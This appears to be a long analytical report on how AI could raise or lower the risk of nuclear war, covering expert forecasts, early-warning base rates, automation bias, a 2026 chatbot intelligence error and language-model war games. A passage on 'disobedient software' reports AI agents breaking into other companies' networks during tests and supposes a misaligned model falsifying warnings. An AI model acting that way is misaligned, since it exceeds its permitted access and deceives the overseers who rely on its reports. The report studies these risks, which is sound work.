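If the overall risk is 5%, the risk in futures with an invasion is 11.5%. These make up a quarter of all futures, so they contribute almost 2.9 of the five percentage points, or about 57% of the total. The other three quarters contribute the remaining 2.1 points, so the risk in those futures is 2.8%.

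Some of that 57% would remain without the invasion, because those futures would still face the 2.8% risk that the others do. If the two groups differ only in the invasion, ruling it out would lower the total risk from 5% to 2.8%. This cut of about 43% is the attributable share. Using the superforecasters' medians, a 19% chance of invasion and a ratio of 1.9, 36% of the risk falls in invasion futures and 21% is attributable to the invasion.

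Even the lower figure in each pair probably overstates how much the event itself would raise the risk of nuclear war. Williams and colleagues warn that these questions, unlike the policy questions, asked what participants would believe if they learned that the event was going to happen. An invasion would be evidence that China's leaders accept great risks and that deterrence is weaker than it looks. Both of these conditions would make nuclear war more likely even if someone stopped the invasion.

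The two medians also come from different distributions of answers. A quarter of the experts gave a ratio of 5.5 or more, and a quarter gave the invasion a probability of 45% or more. Nobody with consistent forecasts could be in both groups, because the invasion would then account for about 250% of the total risk (45% × 5.5). A ratio of 5.5 is possible only if the chance of invasion is 18% or less. Only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters gave usable ratios, so a few people could have shifted the result.

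The experts' other answers cast further doubt on the 43%. Most wars caused by an invasion of Taiwan would presumably involve the United States and China, but the median expert gave that pair only a 10% to 15% chance of being the main cause of a nuclear catastrophe. An invasion might also embolden Russia or North Korea, but that seems unlikely to account for the difference.

This involves AI only if AI changes the chance of an invasion or its consequences. Suppose the expert medians do reflect the causal effect of an invasion, and AI accounts for five of the 25 percentage points of invasion risk, perhaps because Beijing fears falling behind. Removing AI would then lower the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 9%, a modest share, even though a possible invasion would account for a very large share of that risk.

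### AI's share of global catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives figures that appear much closer to an answer. It covers the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, once for catastrophes from any cause and once for those related to AI. The institute then divided each person's estimate for AI-related catastrophes by their estimate for catastrophes from any cause.

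The median expert attributed about 67% of the risk this century to AI if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The share was roughly 30% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. The chance of a catastrophe of any kind was 15% under rapid progress.

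These figures don't measure AI's share of nuclear risk, because the total also includes pandemics, loss of control over AI and everything else that could kill a tenth of humanity. Suppose nuclear war makes up four of the 15 percentage points in the rapid world. If engineered pandemics and loss of control account for all ten AI-related points, AI's share of nuclear risk is zero. If AI accounts for three of the four nuclear points, and the other seven AI-related points come from elsewhere, its share is 75%. Both cases are consistent with the panel's 67%.

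It is also unclear which wars respondents counted. The institute's summary refers both to "AI-related" catastrophes and to catastrophes that AI directly causes. A nuclear war that began when a president trusted a faulty AI warning would fit the first description better than the second. Respondents who gave AI a high share of the risk argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. This argument is about AI's involvement in wars rather than the additional wars it causes. Respondents who gave AI a low share considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right.

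The medians allow a rough estimate of the risk from catastrophes unrelated to AI. In the rapid world, subtracting AI-related catastrophes leaves about five percentage points. In the slow world, AI risk is 2% and makes up 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7% and the remainder is again about five points. These figures suggest that faster AI progress adds catastrophes that respondents called AI-related and barely changes the risk of others. This could be because respondents counted AI-triggered nuclear wars as AI-related or because they thought AI has little effect on nuclear war, but the panel's figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

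This panel's experts specialize in AI, while those in the 2024 study specialize in nuclear weapons. AI specialists may see more clearly what future systems could do, but they may know less about how a government would respond to a warning of attack.

### AI in nuclear command, and the views of practitioners

In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022), Wehsener, Walker and colleagues asked a team from the forecasting platform Metaculus how likely the United States and China each were to make a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, an essential part of their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Metaculus draws such teams from the most accurate 2% of its forecasters. The team's median forecast was 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

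Those figures are lower than the forecasters' estimates of adoption itself, because a country counted only if it adopted neural networks by January 2028 and credible public reporting confirmed it by January 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of adopting them and a 35% chance that the public would learn of it, which multiply to 21%. For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, or about 10%. The team generally thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks but less likely to be found out.

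The question covered uses such as planning missile trajectories, choosing targets, cleaning up noisy signals and resisting jamming. It did not mention judging whether an attack is under way, the use most closely tied to inadvertent war. The team forecast only adoption, not how much a neural network in NC3 would raise or lower the risk.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent survey of practitioners. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank that also worked on the Metaculus forecasts, surveyed 111 people, 87% of whom had worked for the U.S. government. Asked about escalation between the United States and China, 54% said AI would increase the risk, 7% said it would reduce it and 27% were uncertain. Most of the rest said it would depend on how the two countries use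 AI and which is ahead.

These percentages show which way informed opinion leans, but not how large an effect respondents expect. If every respondent thought AI would raise the risk of war by a hundredth, 100% would say it increases the risk, but AI's share would be about 1%. The survey's nuclear section did not ask for a probability of nuclear war with or without AI, so nobody can turn its results into AI's share of the risk.

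A self-selected group of 42 respondents, mostly specialists in defense or in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, answered the nuclear section. Half said the risks of adding current or near-term AI to NC3 outweigh the benefits, 21% viewed it positively, and 29% were neutral or had mixed views. About 76% expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, for better or worse.

Sixty-two percent of respondents ranked erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three dangers. The same proportion chose automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, when leaders have little time. In written comments, respondents feared an accidental war more than a deliberate attack, and some worried that a weaker state might build an automatic retaliation system that malfunctions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that respondents most clearly named better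 verification of limits on nuclear weapons as a benefit, so even a group wary of AI in NC3 expected it to reduce some nuclear dangers.

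## AI in early warning, intelligence and nuclear command

US nuclear early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. The United States is now modernizing its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that advances in AI could improve how the military processes, verifies and presents warnings.

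### From the sensor to the president

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who listed eight places in a nuclear force where AI can be used. Three of these, weapons research, maintenance and routine force management, are far from any launch decision. The other five lie on the path between a sensor and a launch order.

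Early warning begins when a satellite registers a bright infrared spot and a program has to distinguish a rocket plume from a wildfire or sunlight on clouds. Machine learning can improve this sorting, but training data from test launches contain no examples of a real attack. Other software then combines the reports from satellites and radars. Intelligence summaries reach leaders separately, often weeks earlier, and cover troop movements, intercepted messages and what the rival seems to intend. If a warning looks real, planners give the president a set of options, and AI could help draft them, along with the targets and expected casualties. Communications networks link the people who are conferring and carry any order to the forces, and AI could route those messages around damaged parts of the network.

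The specialists considered research one of the safer uses of AI, but thought using AI to help leaders make decisions was potentially an extreme risk. One of them also argued that the time it takes to pass messages between governments through diplomats can let a crisis cool. The Pentagon, however, wants AI largely for its speed.

### Launching by machine and misleading a human

Many analysts worry more about AI misleading leaders than about machines with launch authority, because AI can change what leaders believe without anyone making a deliberate political choice. A government would have to make such a choice to hand the launch decision to a machine, and Vox found no sign that any government is trying to build such a system. But one office adopts a tool because it saves time, another relies on the output, and eventually a president depends on a chain of software that nobody has examined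 as a whole. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout the command system, and in the conventional sensors and intelligence that feed it, may give leaders false confidence in what they are told.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Herbert Lin, who studies technology and security, argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that even accurate AI output can contribute to a catastrophe. In one of their scenarios, a program correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees possible preparations in what may be a routine movement. AI also delivers warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can digest them.

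Their main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that the United States could end sooner, and without losing more troops, by destroying a city with a nuclear weapon. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it. When it would kill 2 million, 27.6% of a separate group did. Slovic calls this insensitivity to large numbers "psychic numbing". When participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate.

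The result is relevant to AI mainly because AI could help draft the list of options a president sees. If adding an extreme option can raise support for a nuclear strike by several percentage points, it matters who or what drafts that list, even when every casualty estimate on it is correct. However, the experiment did not involve AI, and its participants were ordinary citizens answering a hypothetical question. A president would be just as prone to psychic numbing when reading a memo written without AI.

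### How much a warning is worth

The meaning of an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Imagine a detector that catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 watches without an attack. With three watches a day, it would give a false alarm about once every nine years. If π is the chance that a given watch includes an attack, then

P(attack | alarm) = 0.99π / [0.99π + 0.0001(1 − π)]

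Suppose π, the chance of an attack during any one watch, is 1 in 100,000 in calm times. Ten million watches would include 100 attacks. The detector would catch 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms would be real. If a crisis raises π to 1 in 1,000, the same number of watches would include 10,000 attacks. The detector would catch 9,900 of them and still give about 1,000 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms would be real.

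Even the figure for calm periods may overstate the chance that an alarm is real. The nuclear experts' median forecast of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2045 works out to about 0.24% a year, or roughly two in a million per watch. At that rate, only about 2% of alarms would be real.

AI can make a false alarm more dangerous without affecting the warning system, by causing leaders to overestimate the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds. Suppose the system is equally accurate in calm and in crisis, and its alarm is 10,000 times as likely to sound when there is an attack as when there isn't. If a flawed AI-written intelligence summary convinces leaders that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000, the alarm will make them 91% sure of an attack when they should be only 9% sure.

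A second sensor helps a great deal, provided that it fails independently of the first. In the last row of this table, one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also appears on the second, perhaps because both feeds pass through the same fusion software:

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, calm | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% | 91% |
| One alarm, while an independent sensor detects nothing | 0.1% | 9% |
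| Alarms from two independent sensors | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| Alarms from two sensors that share some errors | 49% | 99% |

An officer who doesn't know about the shared software would put the figure in the bottom row at 99.9% instead of 49%. In the false alarm of November 1979, leaders could check the faulty computer against sensors that did not depend on it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. A fusion program that reports a single confidence score could hide both the separate sensor readings and the size of the apparent attack.

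A better detector also changes how people respond to its alarms. If AI cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, an alarm in a crisis would be 99% likely to be real. False alarms would be much rarer, but a leader who would fire only when at least 95% sure, and who would have held back with the older detector, would now act on a false alarm if one occurred.

### Automation bias

The calculation assumes that people weigh a machine's output correctly, but automation bias may prevent this. Psychologists have studied the bias mostly in aviation and medicine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. On the monitoring part, people with the aid did worse than people without it. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when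 their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in a national-security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task with help from a human or an AI adviser. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and leveled off among those with the most. Warning crews can train until they know a system's weaknesses, but presidents rarely have time to, so they may resemble the participants with a little knowledge.

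SIPRI adds that an opaque recommendation can push a decision-maker toward action, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to check it. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, also argues that AI decision support may bias nuclear decisions toward escalation. Researchers have also run language models through simulated crises, but those experiments test what a model would choose and don't measure how far a human would trust it. None of the experiments on automation bias tested real nuclear commanders under real pressure, so they show that the bias exists but not how often it would change a launch decision.

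### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an incident from the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. According to an intelligence report that circulated through the U.S. military, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

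ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts CNN's version of how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI a second time, to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Its account rests on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

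The formatting may have done as much harm as the original mistake. An officer who received the report had no obvious reason to think that a machine was involved, so this was not ordinary automation bias. The wider system also made such a lapse easier. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that officials complained that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards.

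One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, wrote that the incident could have led to human extinction. That claim skips several steps between the error and nuclear use. The boarding would have had to go ahead, China to respond with force, and the two governments to let the fighting escalate until one of them chose to use nuclear weapons or mistakenly believed it was under nuclear attack. The alleged cargo was weapon components, not a weapon, and the published accounts mention no change in the readiness of either country's nuclear forces.

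Suppose, purely for illustration, that a boarding leads to shooting one time in ten, shooting leads to a major war one time in ten, and such a war leads to a nuclear catastrophe one time in ten. Each boarding would then carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. One wrongful boarding every ten years would add 0.01% a year, or about 4% of the annual risk implied by the experts' median forecast. On these assumptions, a single incident is a small danger, but a military that caused several a year would have a serious problem.

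People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly concluded that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing, and no fighting broke out. AI's contribution is any increase it causes in the number of false reports, or in the number that get past review, and one incident is not enough to measure either.

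### What governments have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this a valuable first step. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By mid-2025, according to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear states had explicitly said they would keep such decisions under human control.

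Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes. A later Congress could change the law. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. No treaty requires nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control, and governments have no agreed way to check what software is in each other's command systems.

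The promises to keep a human in the loop are clearest about the final decision. In slides for a November 2025 meeting of Pugwash, an international group of scientists, Lin (2025) asked what "in the loop" covers. It plainly includes the launch decision but may not include the assessment of early-warning data. He also asked what the phrase would mean if the president learned about the world only from screens driven by a language model. The American pledge is broader than most because it covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions (quoted in Vox). Even that may not prevent errors, since a human analyst was in the loop when the false report about the Chinese ship went out.

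The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that human control means little if AI shortens decision times so much that people must rely on it to keep up. It recommends that governments review their nuclear systems for such weaknesses. Delivery vehicles are another gap in pledges of human control. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, according to SIPRI. A human could order its launch, in keeping with every pledge, and have little control over what it did afterwards.

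### Intruders and disobedient software

AI can also help attackers break into NC3. An intruder could corrupt a machine-learning system so that it misjudges a threat, or disable it and blind the defender at a critical moment. Disabling it may be more dangerous during a crisis, because a government that loses its warning systems may suspect that an attack has begun. The risk depends largely on how isolated the equipment is. Using commercial systems in future American NC3, as some have proposed, could give intruders more ways in. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is already using AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Because AI is improving both attacks and defenses, it could make NC3 either more or less secure overall.

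An AI system could also act against its operators' intentions. Biddle describes incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. None involved nuclear systems, but they show that an AI agent with a legitimate task can break into systems that nobody told it to enter. A model inside a military network might do this by accident, or a misaligned one might deliberately falsify warnings.

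### Why this channel may be small

The first argument for a small effect is that nuclear organizations are cautious. *AI Frontiers* argues that leaders will never hand AI the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to do so than elected ones. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch. Delegation also faces practical obstacles, since no data exist from which a model could learn how nuclear wars unfold, and rivals might manipulate its inputs.

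Militaries also have less use for AI in nuclear operations than in conventional ones. Conventional forces need help finding moving targets and striking them repeatedly, while nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. *AI Frontiers* cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, which found no projects that used AI for nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon also gives nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

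This evidence is persuasive about machines with launch authority. The procurement study is weaker than it looks, because a military would probably keep its most sensitive nuclear projects out of published requests. More fundamentally, caution inside NC3 gives little protection against errors that start outside it. The Pentagon's current priorities include intelligence analysis, the field in which the ship error arose. *AI Frontiers* itself lists miscalculation among the ways AI is making nuclear war more likely. A machine can mislead even a president who trusts only his own judgment, because he forms that judgment from briefings.

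Caution about using AI will also weaken with time, because governments replace command systems every few decades and by 2060 the people running them will have worked with AI all their lives. This caution also slows the adoption of AI that would catch false alarms, so it reduces the benefits as well as the dangers.

This channel adds even less risk when measured against a baseline in which AI stopped advancing in late 2026, because some analysts would still use today's chatbots carelessly. Future models will probably make fewer errors, though people will check their work less often. The 2024 survey's estimates for keeping high-risk models out of NC3, 20% from experts and 7% from superforecasters, also cover AI that already exists. For the effect of later advances on warning, intelligence and command, a figure near 7% is easier to defend than 20%.

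## Faster wars and escalation to nuclear use

A false warning is most dangerous during a crisis, and the worst crisis would be a conventional war between two nuclear powers. AI is already making conventional war faster. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets. AI Frontiers reports that all sides used AI. The Americans and Israelis used it to sift hundreds of thousands of moving parts for targets, and Iran used it to track and aim at tankers and helicopters. A badly chosen target could not provoke a nuclear reply from Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, but it might provoke one from Russia, China or Pakistan.

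### How speed could turn a conventional war nuclear

Conventional and nuclear forces often share air bases, radars, satellites and communication links, and some missiles can carry either kind of warhead. Analysts call this overlap "entanglement". An attacker that destroys a radar to clear a path for its bombers may unintentionally destroy part of the defender's warning system for nuclear missiles.

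Faster targeting makes such mistakes more likely. An officer who has to review a thousand proposed targets a day, rather than ten, cannot ask what else happens at each site. Even if the error rate stays the same, a military that strikes twenty times as many targets will make twenty times as many errors. AI could also lower the error rate, for instance by checking every proposed target against a list of suspected nuclear sites, but that check works only if the list is accurate and someone has set the software to use it.

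Autonomous weapons could also set each other off. If one side's drones fire at an approaching swarm, the swarm may fire back before a commander on either side knows about it. Rivals cannot rehearse this together because neither will reveal how its systems behave. According to AI Frontiers, the first real encounter will probably come in the middle of a live confrontation. Writers sometimes call the result a "flash war", by analogy with flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. No one can halt a war the way a stock exchange halts trading. But the drones in this scenario carry no nuclear weapons, so their fight becomes nuclear only if leaders learn of heavy losses and decide that they have to hit back harder.

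Those leaders would also have less time to change their minds. People under pressure tend to stick with the first ideas they hear, and AI Frontiers notes that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its first days, before longer discussion ruled them out. Recordings of Kennedy's advisers discussing the crisis run to 43 hours.

AI Frontiers also argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which steer around radars and defenses, cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to under 10. That seems too strong for states with infrared satellites, which would still detect the rocket launch but would have less time to work out where the weapon was heading. A state that relies on ground radar would lose much more time. It is also unclear how much AI contributes to this, since the weapon's flight path is the main reason detection is delayed.

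### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India's strikes on Pakistani bases in May 2025 show how close a conventional attack can come to nuclear assets. The conflict followed a terrorist attack in Kashmir. India blamed a Pakistan-based group, and Pakistan denied any involvement. After India suspended a treaty on shared rivers, Pakistan promised to respond with "full force across the complete spectrum of national power". The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* describes this as a thinly veiled nuclear threat. India bombed nine sites on 6 May, the two sides exchanged drone attacks, and India then hit at least 11 military sites before the fighting stopped on 10 May.

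One of them was Nur Khan airbase, just over a mile from the military body that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. The two sides disagree about the damage. An official who visited the base told reporters the strike had destroyed two roofs and hit the hangar of a refueling plane that was airborne at the time. A senior Indian officer said it had hit an operations command center. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the attack "left us with no option but to retaliate". In the same report, carried by the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, the political scientist Christopher Clary said Pakistan may have seen the strike as more dangerous than India intended.

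A second site, Kirana Hills near the Sargodha airbase, is more contested. It reportedly contains an underground nuclear storage facility. The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025) reports that India's director general of air operations said soon after the strikes that India had not hit Kirana Hills, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a radiation leak anywhere in Pakistan. Something could still have landed on the hills without causing a leak. In August 2026 Anil Chauhan, formerly India's top military officer, gave a different account, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). He said India did not aim at the hills but had sent loitering munitions toward Sargodha to find radars. These weapons circle for about two hours and come down if they find no target,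 so one may have hit a hill.

If Chauhan is right, a weapon that searched for its own target may have struck a suspected nuclear site that no one chose to attack, which is the kind of accident that analysts of entanglement fear. Such a strike would not have required advanced AI, since radar-seeking munitions have existed for decades. India's defense research agency, DRDO, circulated a press digest with a headline crediting AI in the defeat of Pakistan's air attacks, but shooting down drones is a different task from choosing targets near nuclear sites.

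Pakistan responded with conventional weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* finds that no India–Pakistan crisis, including this one, involved signals truly meant to show preparations for nuclear use. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) draws on earlier work that credits de-escalation in such crises to "mutual confidence", meaning that each side trusts the other not to force it into a humiliating defeat or a nuclear exchange.

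People also controlled the pace at the end. When Pakistan called at about ten in the morning to ask for talks, the head of India's air force asked Chauhan whether he should still strike Sargodha. Chauhan had time to call off the strike, but The Week quotes him as saying he replied, "Go ahead."

The confidence that BASIC describes may be harder to maintain next time. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found that the conflict produced an unprecedented amount of false information, which still obscures what happened. A year later the two countries were telling different stories about it, and Pervaiz's *One Year After Pahalgam* (2026) examines how those stories could shape the next crisis. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them.

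### Language models in simulated crises

Militaries already use language models to advise human planners, Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). A model that tends to recommend escalation could lead planners to escalate a war. Researchers have used war games to test whether models do this.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which a single language model controlled all eight imaginary nations in each simulation. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and every turn the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The team tested five models in three scenarios, with ten simulations of each combination. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and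 following instructions used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1–0.2% of their actions, and the standard GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

All five models tended to build up their armed forces, and in some runs escalation rose by more than half in one turn. These models are now outdated, but comparing them still shows that a result for one generation may not hold for the next. GPT-3.5 was one of the most aggressive, and its successor, GPT-4, was one of the least.

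*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three much stronger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two rival powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had 1,944 warheads and a small army, and the other had 347 warheads and a huge army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended move and then privately chose its real one. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, and both sides moved at the same time.

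In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the line that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening an all-out nuclear attack. The models differed a good deal:

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical use or higher | Games in which it reached threats against cities or higher | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
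|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. Payne added random accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one. These accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, and no other model did. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

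GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when games had a deadline. In games without one, it reached the tactical level 17% of the time and lost to both other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it reached that level every time and won 75% of the time. A safety test that used only open-ended games would not have revealed this effect.

### What the games measure

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) presents the 95% figure as the share of crises with nuclear threats, but in the paper, 95% of games had tactical nuclear use and all of them had some nuclear signaling. The paper's measure of use is also loose, because it counts any move at or above limited nuclear use on the ladder of options, and two of the higher rungs are only threats. A model that jumped straight to threatening cities would count as having used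 a nuclear weapon.

The rules also favored escalation. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, a side that made concessions usually lost it, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats of all-out attack gained little territory until one side had crossed the tactical nuclear threshold, which gave both players a reason to cross it. The written scenarios encouraged escalation too. In one, the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. A careful human player might also have used nuclear weapons in that game.

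In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a very different result from Payne's. Their game was a border crisis in which models set their own goals and described their moves freely. The two sides avoided war, both in the original version and when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They suspect that escalation comes from the objective rather than the model's character. But they ran each version only a few times, and their design differed from Payne's in several ways, so they can't say which difference mattered.

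In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the training data instead. Nuclear strategists have written a lot about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where they don't enter the training data. Both explanations could be true. A model may have learned mostly aggressive ways to pursue a goal but do little harm until someone gives it one.

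*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, used multiple-choice questions instead of scored games. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they chose nuclear threats in 8–22% of answers. One of the eight was GPT-5.2, which had reached Payne's tactical level in 64% of its games.

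Part of that gap comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. A model that rarely recommends nuclear use in any single answer can therefore have a high chance of recommending it at some point in a crisis if a leader keeps asking.

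The models also often changed their answers when a question was repeated with the options in a different order. Each model saw every question five times and gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may reflect real differences in policy. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models became far less willing to launch when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, a difference that is harder to defend.

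*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people, which neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues did. In its war game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president in a standoff near Taiwan, in which an AI-enabled weapon later misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Older OpenAI models played the same game by simulating whole teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9.

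Some of the differences made the models more cautious than the experts. They more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the AI weapon select targets. The models could not imitate individual people, and describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The game had no nuclear options, so nobody yet knows whether human experts would use nuclear weapons more or less often than a current model in the same crisis.

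Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that these problems are serious enough that no government should let open-ended games with language models inform its plans without a safety case that others can audit. He adds that when a model also decides what each move leads to, as GPT-3.5 did in the 2024 experiment, overly dramatic outcomes can escalate a crisis even if the players are cautious. He still thinks such games are useful for finding faults in models that might advise commanders, and this is probably the best use of Payne's results too.

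Leo Keay's essay for the British defense think tank RUSI, *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, reaches a less alarming conclusion. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war among the United States, China and Russia in 2035. The first side to use nuclear weapons usually did so when it was about to lose the regional war, not when its survival was at stake. Nuclear strikes were mostly limited and aimed at military targets, and wars tended to end in stalemate or bargaining. His exercises with human players had similar results, but they do not independently confirm the simulations, because he had built lessons from such exercises into them. The essay gives no rates for these outcomes.

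Keay and Payne disagree less than their headlines suggest. In both sets of simulations, models often used or threatened limited nuclear strikes but rarely went on to all-out war. A limited strike on a military target might kill thousands of people, well short of the 10 million deaths that define a nuclear catastrophe. Neither set of simulations shows how often real leaders could stop at limited strikes after seeing cities burn on television and losing half their communications.

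### When speed itself would matter

None of these results isolates the effect of speed. Payne's deadlines specified the turn on which a model would lose, but not how many minutes it had to think. Speed causes nuclear use only if a war turns nuclear when fought fast and the same war, between the same leaders, would not have turned nuclear if fought slowly.

That rules out one important path, in which a government uses nuclear weapons because it is losing, as in Keay's simulations. A faster war may make this happen sooner without being the cause. A slower war would also end in nuclear use unless the delay gave diplomats time to arrange a ceasefire. A very fast war might even end before the loser could organize a nuclear response.

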